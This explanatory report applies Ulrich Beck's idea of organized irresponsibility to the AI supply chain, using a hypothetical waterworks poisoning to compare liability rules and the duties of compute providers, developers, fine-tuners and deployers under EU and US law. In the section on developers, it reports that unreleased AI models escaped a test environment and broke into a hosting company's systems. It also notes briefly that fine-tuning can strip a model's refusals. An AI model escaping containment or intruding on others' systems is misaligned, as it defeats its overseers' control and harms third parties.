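# Organized irresponsibility in the AI supply chain: how accountability for catastrophic harm diffuses

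## What organized irresponsibility means, and who is in the AI supply chain

Organized irresponsibility is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a situation in which institutions together produce a danger, but their rules for proof and blame let each of them escape responsibility for it. Beck developed the idea in the 1980s, thinking mostly about chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because one firm rarely builds a finished AI product alone. Some companies make chips or rent out computers, while others gather data or train, adapt or resell models. Together they form the AI supply chain. Most of them could contribute to the same catastrophe, meaning mass death or injury or a very large economic loss.

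In a hypothetical case, one firm trains a general-purpose model. A second trains it further on records from water-treatment plants so that it can set chemical doses. The model runs on a third firm's computers, and a fourth firm sells the finished service to city waterworks. A sensor fails, the system overdoses a large city's water supply, and several hundred people die. Each firm then defends itself, and they could all be telling the truth. The firm that trained the original model says that its terms forbade safety-critical uses and that somebody else had since altered the model. The firm that altered it blames a flaw in the original, whose training data it never saw. The computer owner says it rents out machines and does not look at what its customers run on them. The seller says it bought a tested product and followed the instructions.

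### Beck's argument

Beck (1986) made an early version of this argument about contaminated farmland in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of his book *Risk Society*. In his account, farmers spread the fertilizer, but European farm policy pushes them to overproduce to survive. The chemical industry supplies the fertilizer. The authorities could have banned or restricted the toxic products long ago but keep licensing them with scientists' support, yet neither officials nor scientists till the soil. Each group can therefore pass the blame to another. Beck argued that when labor is divided this finely, "everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause," so all the parties are complicit and none has to answer for the harm.

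Beck named the idea two years later in *Gegengifte* (1988), which appeared in English in 1995 as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*. Its third chapter is titled "Industrial Fatalism: Organised Irresponsibility". *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* (Galantino, 2022) points out that the American sociologist C. Wright Mills had used the phrase in 1951 for organizations so remote and impersonal that the people under them could no longer see who held power. Beck applied it to harm, and connected the political question of who answers for a decision to the legal question of who pays for it.

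In *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft*, Beck (1991) argued that existing rules fail because nuclear, chemical, ecological and genetic dangers differ from the risks of early industry in three ways. They have no boundary in place, time or social group. Nobody can attribute them under the prevailing rules of causation, guilt and liability, and nobody can compensate for them or insure against them. He compared the existing controls to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft.

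The point about attribution matters most. Liability law developed around cases in which a single culprit's act causes an injury. When several contributors cause the injury together, each can truthfully say that its part would have done no harm without the others. A victim who must prove that one particular defendant caused the injury will then often lose, and the stricter the court is about proof, the safer every contributor is from liability. In a passage on pollution that Galantino quotes, Beck wrote that "both culpability and innocence are provable under the prevailing rules of proof".

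It matters to him that these dangers come from human decisions. Beck, in *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in 2008, called them "manufactured uncertainties": side effects of the same scientific and economic progress that was supposed to solve problems. An earthquake has no author. A manufactured risk, a danger that industry, science or finance creates, has authors, and they are seldom the people it hurts. Some decide and profit while others bear the unforeseen consequences without having had a say. (Beck's own vocabulary wandered. In 1991 he kept "risk" for what insurers could calculate and "danger" for what they could not; by 2008 danger came from nature and risk from human decisions.)

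Beck called the rules that settle these matters relations of definition, on the model of Marx's relations of production. He explored them through four groups of questions. Who determines that a product is hazardous: those who make it, those who benefit from it or those it may hurt? What knowledge of causes counts, and who may demand information from whom? What counts as proof when all the knowledge is contested and probabilistic? Who decides on compensation?

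Whoever answers these questions settles much of the outcome before any accident happens. In the waterworks case, the first firm probably chose which safety tests to run and which results to publish. Three or four companies hold the logs that might explain the overdose, and the victims may have no right to see them. A court would have to decide whether a weakness that shows up once in a million doses "caused" this overdose. Beck's own example is from 1985, when a German expert council reported that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous on average, and added that dangerous concentrations sometimes turned up in children living near industrial emitters. Beck objected that asking about the average already leaves out the people whose exposure differs from it.

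### The problem of many hands, and the part law plays

People often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) distinguishes three senses of "responsibility" alone: being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care for a task, and owing a justification to those affected by one's conduct. For studying institutions, it is more useful to keep responsibility as the broad term and define the other two more narrowly. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it.

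Liability, accountability and moral responsibility can easily fall on different parties. The seller of the waterworks service might be liable for damages even though it did nothing wrong. The firm that trained the model might have to explain itself to a regulator and accept new restrictions on its business, yet never pay a victim. An engineer who noticed the weakness and kept quiet may be morally responsible but neither liable nor accountable.

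The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming the person at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the body as a whole, arguing that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to judge each person individually by a causal test and a volitional one, roughly whether the person contributed to the outcome and whether they did so willingly. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) addresses the same problem in complex organizations.

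Philosophers have since doubted that individual responsibility is as hard to identify as Thompson feared. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions premature and attribute them mainly to a flawed method. They also distinguish a responsibility void, where none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where at least some of those responsible answer for different features of it. The waterworks case looks like fragmentation. One firm may be responsible for a weakness it never disclosed, another for testing only with healthy sensors, and the seller for leaving no human check on the dose. When responsibility is fragmented, a legislature can hold the contributors accountable for the whole outcome, but in a void it has no individual responsibility to build on and must simply designate someone to pay.

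Thompson traces the problem of many hands to the number of contributors, so it can arise among well-meaning people under almost any rules. Beck adds that people make the rules of proof and blame, that some parties gain from these rules, and that different rules would place blame on different parties. Thompson's remedy is to examine individuals more closely, whereas Beck wanted to change what a victim has to prove.

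The legal theorist Scott Veitch goes further than either. His *Law and Irresponsibility* (2007) studies large-scale harms, including human rights violations, colonialism and environmental or nuclear devastation, and argues that legal institutions deflect responsibility as much as they assign it. In *The Perfect Storm*, Veitch (2024) extends the argument to AI, where he sees capitalism and digital power producing new forms of organized irresponsibility beyond the reach of conventional legal mechanisms. Beck considers liability law outdated but repairable. If Veitch is right, deflecting responsibility is part of how law normally works, and we should expect each new liability statute to create new ways of avoiding responsibility.

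### The case against Beck

Critics find Beck's account too sweeping. The British sociologist Gabe Mythen, in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, objects that Beck draws on a narrow range of examples and overlooks how unevenly risks fall. According to Galantino, the sociologist Anthony Giddens thought that the lack of an obvious culprit could equally lead to lawsuits and scapegoating instead of impunity, because everyone becomes a potential defendant.

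Lawyers have a more damaging reply, which is that the rules for holding single culprits liable changed. In the mid-1990s the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner, in *Die unsichtbare "Cupola"*, listed ways that courts and parliaments had relaxed the requirement to prove causation in environmental cases. Some reversed the burden of proof, so that the defendant had to show it had *not* caused the harm. Others accepted statistical evidence or extended the joint liability of several polluters. Market-share liability makes each producer pay in proportion to its sales when nobody can tell whose product hurt whom. The American Superfund law, passed in 1980, eight years before *Gegengifte*, can make companies connected with a contaminated site pay to clean it up.

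Teubner's title refers to the "cupola", the governing body of the Mafia. Italian trial courts had given bosses long sentences for belonging to it, without proof that they took a concrete part in the crime, while a higher court for years denied that the body existed. Teubner argued that environmental liability now works in a similar way, with every member of a group paying because it belongs to the group. He recognized that a firm has less reason to be careful when it pays for its neighbors' carelessness as well as its own, and that some members will leave the others to pay for precautions. But a legal system that imposes this kind of liability is able to attribute harm with many causes.

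Beck's defenders answer that a conviction can leave the organization that produced the harm untouched. Galantino gives two Italian trials as examples. The proceedings after a grave accident at the ThyssenKrupp works in Turin in 2007 revealed serious individual responsibility. In her reading, naming a dangerous person also excused everyone else and preserved the belief that such an organization can fully control its hazards. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, a court convicted seven members of the national Major Risks Commission of manslaughter. By 2015 six of them had been acquitted, and the seventh, a civil protection official, had a two-year sentence. The local administrators who had not dealt with weak buildings faced no legal consequences.

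The defense has some force but also a serious weakness. If an acquittal shows organized irresponsibility and a conviction shows scapegoating, no verdict could count against Beck's theory.

Beck himself offers a better reply. He recalled that when a nineteenth-century factory worker was injured, the cause could have been the worker putting his arm into the machine the wrong way, the engineer's design, or the owner driving up the pace. The question could not be settled scientifically because causation is always ambiguous, so societies settled it through conflict, agreements and new legal norms. He wanted ecological harm handled the same way. His proposed reforms included shifting burdens of proof (he cited California's environmental laws as a first step), opening expert committees to dissenting experts, and reforming liability law. He thought small changes there might have large effects because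 they apply everywhere and for a long time.

"Organized irresponsibility" can therefore refer to two theses. The stronger one is that dangers with many makers, by their nature, can't be attributed to anyone, which Teubner's list refutes. The weaker one is that inherited rules fail to attribute these dangers until somebody forces a change. Teubner's list is compatible with this weaker thesis, which is the one worth testing on AI.

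### Four firms and who pays

Four roles matter most in the AI supply chain. A compute provider rents out computing power that others use to train or run models. A developer trains a general-purpose model, which can serve many different tasks. A fine-tuner, who may be a company or a single person, trains an existing model further and so changes its behavior. A deployer puts an AI system to use or offers it to users. The chips and the original model are upstream, and the final user is downstream. One company may fill several roles at once. Kusche (2023) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk* that most AI systems contain components and code that their builders took from open-source libraries, and the interaction of these parts can make it extremely difficult to trace a failure to one component and so to its producer.

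Who pays depends on a few legal rules, which the waterworks case can illustrate. Suppose the loss is $1 billion. A court that knew all the facts would assign 50 percent of the fault to the fine-tuner, 30 percent to the deployer, 20 percent to the developer and none to the compute provider. The fine-tuner has $10 million in assets and the deployer has $90 million, while the developer could pay the full $1 billion. Nobody has insurance.

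Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The victims must show that a firm was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the deaths. If they prove this against all three firms, and each owes only its own share, the developer pays $200 million and the other two pay everything they have. The victims collect $300 million and bear the remaining $700 million of the loss.

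Joint and several liability lets the victims collect the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. Here, they would collect the full $1 billion from the developer. The developer would then have recourse, a right to recover the others' shares: $500 million from the fine-tuner and $300 million from the deployer. But the fine-tuner has only $10 million and the deployer $90 million, so the developer would bear $900 million of the loss despite being only a fifth at fault. The rule shifts the burden of the small firms' unpaid shares from the victims to the richest defendant.

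Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence. Legislators use it for activities such as air traffic and nuclear power, where accidents sometimes happen even when everyone takes care. The court must still decide whether the defendant caused the harm, as the German economists Feess and Seeliger explain in a textbook on environmental policy.

| Rule | What the victims must prove | What they collect | What they bear themselves |
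|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, each firm owing its share | Carelessness and cause, against three firms | $300 million | $700 million |
| Negligence, joint and several | The same | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Negligence, proof succeeds only against the deployer | Carelessness and cause, against one firm | $90 million | $910 million |
| Strict liability for the deployer alone | That its service caused the deaths | $90 million | $910 million |
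| Strict liability for the developer alone | That its model caused the deaths | $1 billion | Nothing |

Under strict liability for the deployer, these victims have less to prove than in a negligence claim, but they receive no more money than if that claim succeeded. This is because the deployer is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it can cause. Which firm is liable therefore matters as much as how strict the liability is. All the figures also depend on the victims proving causation. Beck criticized Germany's genetic engineering law on this point. It provided for liability without fault but left the burden of proof with the injured, who, he wrote, had therefore been assigned the losses in advance.

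### What would count for or against Beck

AI has produced few large disasters to study, so most of the evidence on his thesis has to come from statutes, from contracts, and from older industries with a longer record, such as the chemical industry after Bhopal or nuclear power with its single liable operator. Five questions can be put to all of them:

1. Does someone answer to the victims without proof of fault?
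2. Does that party control the risk?
3. Can it pay?
4. Must it produce the evidence?
5. Can it shed the liability by contract or company structure?

If the answer to the first four questions is yes and the answer to the last is no, the arrangement is a counterexample to Beck, however many firms helped create the danger. An arrangement that fails on most of the questions supports him, even if it leads to many lawsuits. Given Giddens's point about scapegoats, the number of trials is not a useful measure. The
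test is whether the party held accountable could have prevented the harm.

If the weaker thesis holds for AI, victims and regulators would find it easier to show that a harm was real than to show which firm caused it. Companies would hold the evidence on cause, and outsiders would have only weak rights to demand it. Any blame would fall downstream, on a deployer or an individual operator with little money and little control over the model, though this prediction is an extension of Galantino's cases more than of anything Beck wrote. Reformers would announce strict liability but still require the injured to prove cause, as the German legislature did with genetic engineering.

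Insurance provides another test of Beck's view, without the need to interpret a verdict. Beck treated private insurers' refusal to cover a technology as the sign that it had passed from calculable risk into incalculable danger. Evidence against him would be insurers selling enough cover for catastrophic AI harm to matter to the victims, while evidence for him would be insurers excluding such harm or limiting cover to far less than the possible loss.

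## What each firm in the chain controls and which duties it has

A firm can prevent harm only if it has some control over the model, the computers or the people who use them, so it helps to know who supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) maps these relationships. The researchers started with 36 developers and searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for news stories, press releases and company blogs about each one's deals. They then used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organizations, or 4,520 after the researchers dropped those that rarely appeared. When they reviewed 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every detail, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that they could not check.

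Google has the most ties, 1,345, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The method would have produced much of this ranking anyway, because the search started from 36 firms that include all 15 of the best-connected. Cen and colleagues warn that this choice of starting firms skews the results.

The ranking of which firms are furthest upstream is harder to dismiss. It uses a score called SpringRank, which is higher for firms that mostly supply others and lower for firms that mostly buy. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC ranks first, followed by two chip designers, Groq and Broadcom, and three computing infrastructure providers, Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN. None of these six was on the starting list. Buyers such as the US military, Uber and Salesforce rank at the bottom.

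The map also suggests that the chain is concentrated. The best-connected tenth of companies account for 80 percent of all ties between companies. The map includes 740 companies in chips and computing power, but the ties are as concentrated as if about 18 companies shared them equally. For models, the figures are 1,204 and about 28. Every tie counts the same, so a pilot project announced in a press release has as much weight as a multibillion-dollar chip order. The researchers think that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

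The map leaves out private deals and most non-English sources, and it covers large developers most densely. About 80 percent of the relationships are each supported by only one document. A small company that never issues a press release, like the seller in the waterworks case, would probably not appear.

### Control upstream, responsibility downstream

The map shows 924 organizations within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 within two steps of OpenAI, counting only the supply of goods and services. Suppose a model from a developer of this size handles failed sensors badly. Hundreds of firms may build products on that model, and each is responsible for its own product, but none of them can retrain the model. The developer could fix the flaw in one place, but it has no particular responsibility for water plants.

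*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds the same mismatch in British financial regulation, data protection and the rules for online platforms. These regimes assume that a regulated firm knows the risks of its activity and controls the tools it uses. When a bank hands a decision to an AI agent, much of the knowledge and control lies with companies further up the chain, but the duty stays with the bank. The paper proposes keeping the bank mainly responsible and regulating its suppliers too. Microsoft, one of the largest of those suppliers, funded the research, so the proposal to regulate suppliers does not favour the sponsor.

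Only a few dozen firms sit at the top of the chain, which is a manageable number for a legislature to regulate. This is also a point against Beck, because a legislature would struggle to find anyone worth regulating if control were as scattered as the total number of firms suggests. But the few dozen firms control different things, and those furthest upstream are not necessarily the best placed to prevent harm. TSMC could stop making chips, but it has no way to notice that a chatbot gives bad advice about chlorine.

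### Compute providers

A compute provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can often tell from patterns in power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. It does not normally look at the data or the model itself. It can cut a customer off, which halts a training run or takes a service offline, but it cannot correct a model's behavior.

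The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for firms that rent out computing power. At most, one whose service forms part of a high-risk system would have to sign an agreement with the system's maker about information and technical help.

Proposals in the United States have gone further. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Part of the proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered domestic customers too. It would have required any company renting out enough computing power to train the largest models to identify the customer, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and be able to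 shut down the customer's work.

The argument for these proposals is that the largest training runs need too many chips to hide, and few companies can supply them. Their main weakness is that a customer's name and order size reveal little about what the model will do. Someone who misuses a finished model may also need only a few chips, far below any reporting threshold.

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS began to close this gap in January 2026 with a rule that required applicants for certain chip licenses to show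 that the recipient would screen its remote users, and to list those from China, Russia and six other places (Federal Register, 2026).

The broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The rule also applies when an existing data center changes its use, so an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer may need a license. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get one.

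"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Running at a typical 40 percent of peak speed, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centers, which makes it harder for a provider to stay below it by splitting a customer's work among sites.

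The rule shows that a government can make compute providers check their customers. But BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from evading the restrictions on physical chip shipments. The rule therefore depends on where a customer is headquartered, and if two customers ran the same dangerous training job, it could apply to only one of them. The compute provider in the waterworks case had an American customer, so the rule would not have required it to check anything.

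### Developers

The developer has more power over how a model behaves than any other firm in the chain. It chooses the training data and decides which tests to run and whether to release the model. Most of the strongest models stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send requests over the internet. This lets the developer keep logs, add filters, correct the model, suspend a customer or withdraw the product.

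A model developer can still have only a partial view of how its model is used when others resell access. In one relationship recorded by Cen and colleagues, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft's cloud service.

Under European law, every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024). If the model poses a "systemic risk", the developer must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says this threshold is under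 review.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement with fines began in August 2026, as the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed other duties but left these in force.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

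California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A sensor failure that led to several hundred people being poisoned would meet the numerical threshold but probably not this second requirement.

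The California law does cover harm before release, which rules about products tend to miss. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident, which appears in 35 documents in the supply-chain data, involved no deployer or customer.

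### Fine-tuners

A fine-tuner knows its own training data and can test the resulting model, but it often knows little about how the original developer trained the model. If it fine-tunes through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to inspect the new training data or refuse the job. If it has its own copy of the model, it can create a new version without anyone else knowing.

EU law rarely treats a fine-tuner as a developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, and so takes on the Act's developer duties, only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's guidelines are a little less rigid. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the underlying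 test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, judged case by case, and that crossing the one-third threshold creates a presumption that they have. Freshfields explains that if the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

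A rough calculation shows how high this threshold is. Training a language model takes computation equal to about six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Fine-tuning a whole model doesn't change the number of parameters, so only the amount of text matters for the comparison. Suppose the developer in the waterworks case used 15 trillion tokens and the fine-tuner used 100 million tokens of plant records. The fine-tuner then used 1/150,000 as much computation as the developer. To reach the threshold, it would need 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as it had. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it.

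There is a reasonable case for setting the line there, because thousands of small firms and hobbyists adapt models, most of them harmlessly, and they could not produce the paperwork that the Act demands of OpenAI or Google. A number is also easier to apply than a judgment about whether a model has really changed. But the computing power used for a modification doesn't show what the modification did. A short training run can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and a regulator could not tell that from the length of the run.

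Fine-tuners that do cross the line have lighter general duties than the original developer, because those duties apply only to the modification, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). If the original model posed a systemic risk, however, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the fine-tuner must also notify the Commission and take on the testing and incident-reporting duties.

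### Deployers

The deployer sees where the system operates and usually hears about accidents first. It can restrict what the system may do, require a person to approve its decisions, or switch it off. In the waterworks case, a rule requiring an operator's approval for any dose above a fixed maximum might have prevented the deaths without any change to the model. But a deployer that rents access to a model cannot inspect or retrain it, and may not be able to keep an old version if the developer replaces it.

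The AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly, for whoever uses a system professionally. The company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name is the system's provider, which is a separate status from provider of the model inside it. The city waterworks is therefore a deployer, and the firm that sold it the service is a provider. The provider has the heavier duties, which include managing risks, documenting the system and designing it for human oversight. The waterworks would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs and suspend its use if it became dangerous.

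A provider's duties can also pass to someone else. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the part of the Act on the supply chain, anyone takes over these duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A fine-tuner can make either of the last two changes as easily as a seller can. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, though a model's developer keeps its separate duties for the model. The original provider must cooperate with the new one, and since the 2026 amendments the article has specified that this involves providing technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes".

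The duty to cooperate disappears if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Without this exception, the duty would substantially address the problem of divided responsibility. In the waterworks case, the developer's terms forbade safety-critical uses. If it supplied a complete AI system on those terms, this article would not require it to warn the fine-tuner about how the system behaves when a sensor fails, even if it knew. The exception is sensible because a company should not have to support uses it prohibited, but it also gives every developer a reason to prohibit high-risk uses on paper, including uses it expects.

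Article 25 separately requires a firm that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This helps a fine-tuner whose supplier approves of its plans, but a supplier that has banned the use is unlikely to sign.

None of this applies to the waterworks yet. The Act counts AI that serves as a safety component in a water supply as high-risk, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the 2026 amendments delayed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Until then, much of the EU's division of responsibility between providers and deployers is not binding.

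### When the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and determine its behavior. A developer that publishes them gives up most of the powers described above. It can't see who runs the model or what they do with it. It can release a corrected version, but people who have copied the old one can keep using it. Its license may still forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to find the violator and sue.

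Once a developer publishes a model, control of each copy passes to whoever has it. The compute provider can still cut off a copy that runs on rented computers, but if a deployer runs the model on its own machines, only the deployer can stop it. Publication also helps accountability, because outsiders can examine the model without the developer's permission and a deployer can preserve the exact version that was running when an accident happened.

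The EU places fewer duties on developers of free, open-source models. They need not prepare documentation for authorities or for firms building on the model, but they must still comply with the copyright and training-data rules. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and a developer loses it by charging for commercial use.

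The developer of an open model with systemic risk must track serious incidents and reduce risks that arise from the model's use, but it has no usage logs and cannot recall published weights. It can fully comply only before publication, when it can still decide to keep the weights private. The law can influence open models only by influencing that decision.

American export law currently adds few duties. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification for some model weights, but the November 2026 rule abolished that classification. The US government restricts who may rent the chips, but a finished model can be sent abroad as a file.

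### Power set against duty

The table gives the position in December 2026, with later starting dates where they matter.

| Role | Power to prevent harm | Information | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Can halt training or take a service offline; cannot correct the model | Customer's identity, number of chips and hours of use; rarely the content | No specific duty under the AI Act; US license rules for large customers based in listed countries |
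| Developer | Can test, correct, restrict or withdraw the model; loses most of this after publishing the weights | Training data and test results; logs only if it controls access | EU documentation duties, plus testing, risk reduction and incident reports for systemic-risk models; California's reporting duties now, New York's from January 2027 |
| Fine-tuner | Can add or remove safeguards and change the model's purpose | Its own data and tests; little about the original training | EU developer duties normally only above one-third of the original computing power; provider duties if it creates a high-risk system, mostly from December 2027 |
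| Deployer | Can limit the system's use, add human checks or switch it off; often cannot change the model | The setting, the users and the accidents | EU duties for high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 |

Fine-tuners have the widest gap between power and duty. They can undo a developer's safety work with a tiny fraction of the original computing power, but the Act may impose almost no duties on them unless their product counts as high-risk. Compute providers have a similar gap on a larger scale, since they can stop a training run but have no general duty to find out whether they should.

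If a developer keeps its weights private, its duties for the model itself match its control fairly well. The match is weaker once the model is part of a particular product. If the developer's terms prohibit that use, its duty to help can end, even though it can still correct or withdraw the model. The firms that sell and use the product then have the most detailed duties in the chain, although they cannot fix the behavior those duties cover and can often only contain it.

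The firms owe nearly all these duties to a regulator, and any fine goes to the state, so a family in the poisoned city would have to bring a separate claim for compensation.

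## How knowledge of the risk is divided between firms

The firms in the waterworks case may have known enough between them to prevent the overdose, but they could all have missed the danger without anyone lying or breaking a rule. Suppose the sensor's manual states that the device reports zero when it loses power. The fine-tuner never read the manual, and its plant records contained only genuine readings, so it trained the model to treat zero as a sign that the water needs more chlorine. The developer had found in tests that the model often acts on a number even when a warning contradicts it, but it didn't know that anyone would connect the model to a pump. The seller knew about the pump and the sensor but had never seen those tests.

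### How building from parts divides knowledge

Engineers build modular software by splitting a large system into parts. Someone who uses a part needs to know what goes in and what comes out, but not how it works inside. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s because it lets them control one part without studying the others. In AI, the hidden details include many that matter for safety. The developer trains a model before knowing most of its uses, and the firms that later build on the model usually don't see the training data or the full test results.

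*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the firms one step further along, but it may know nothing about the rest. The chain can also change while the system is running. For example, if one company's software detects a face in a video, it may send the image to a second company's recognition service, which had no part in the process until then.

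In their view, this limited visibility is a serious problem for risk assessment, on which the EU's AI Act and many other rules depend. A proper assessment requires both the developer's knowledge of how the model was built and the customer's knowledge of how it will be used, so in many cases no firm can do the assessment reliably. Developers also update their models regularly, which can make an old assessment worthless.

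Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user might not learn of a risk even by asking other firms. Suppliers may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, they may not realize that they have created it, or it may arise only when several firms' products work together. A law could force suppliers to reveal what they know, but it would not uncover a risk that none of them knows about. The sensor's zero was harmless until somebody connected the sensor to the model. To find this kind of danger, someone has to test the assembled system, and that job tends to fall to a downstream firm, which may be small and have no AI expertise.

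### Engineers who see harm as someone else's job

Cobbe and colleagues offer an argument but no data of their own. The main evidence on how engineers think about this comes from *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), for which Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people working on AI, most of them for about an hour. The participants included employees of eight companies, ranging from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, along with four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. They came from four continents, and all but one were men.

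The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was the job of someone else in the chain. One engineer working far upstream compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to produce gun barrels. He did not see how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun." Another, who had assembled a translation demo from existing components, declined full responsibility for the underlying software and thought the client who deployed the service should deal with any bias. Even near the end of the chain, a technical lead who built virtual-reality products for defense customers was relieved that program managers kept him away from the users.

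Some of the reasons had little to do with software. One participant said that nobody had given him time at work to think about responsible AI. Another knew all his current clients but expected to lose track if he had 10,000.

Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts and through referrals from participants, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. It also includes people who did act. One company canceled a contract after news reports that the customer was using its software unethically. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition. Another stalled a project to track garment workers after an engineer watched the client's videos of them working from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and the client eventually gave up. In the first and third cases, people acted after learning how a customer was using the software or planned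 to use it. This suggests that ignorance was part of the problem and that modular work doesn't always make people indifferent.

### Later studies of divided responsibility

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sorted the participants in AI supply chains into six roles and listed nine ways in which harm can arise. They treat three of the nine as largely new to AI: diffused responsibility, a shrinking choice of suppliers, and the dependence of many products on the same few models. In their example of diffused responsibility, a developer updates its model and introduces an error into a product built on that model. The firm selling the product may not know about the change or be able to reverse it. Each company can then blame the other, while the injured person goes from one support desk to the next.

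They based the roles on existing datasets and company information, and did not measure how often such disputes occur. They also left out threats to public safety and national security to focus on day-to-day concerns, so their analysis applies only indirectly to catastrophes.

Hiring software is a more concrete example. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews the research literature and three laws but presents no new data. It explains that a résumé-reading program may show no bias by itself but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with another vendor's ranking program and a cutoff score. The paper goes further than Cobbe and colleagues and claims that no single firm could see enough to audit the combined system, even if all the firms cooperated. That seems too strong, because cooperating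 firms could let one auditor run test résumés through the whole system. The paper itself recommends audits of this kind.

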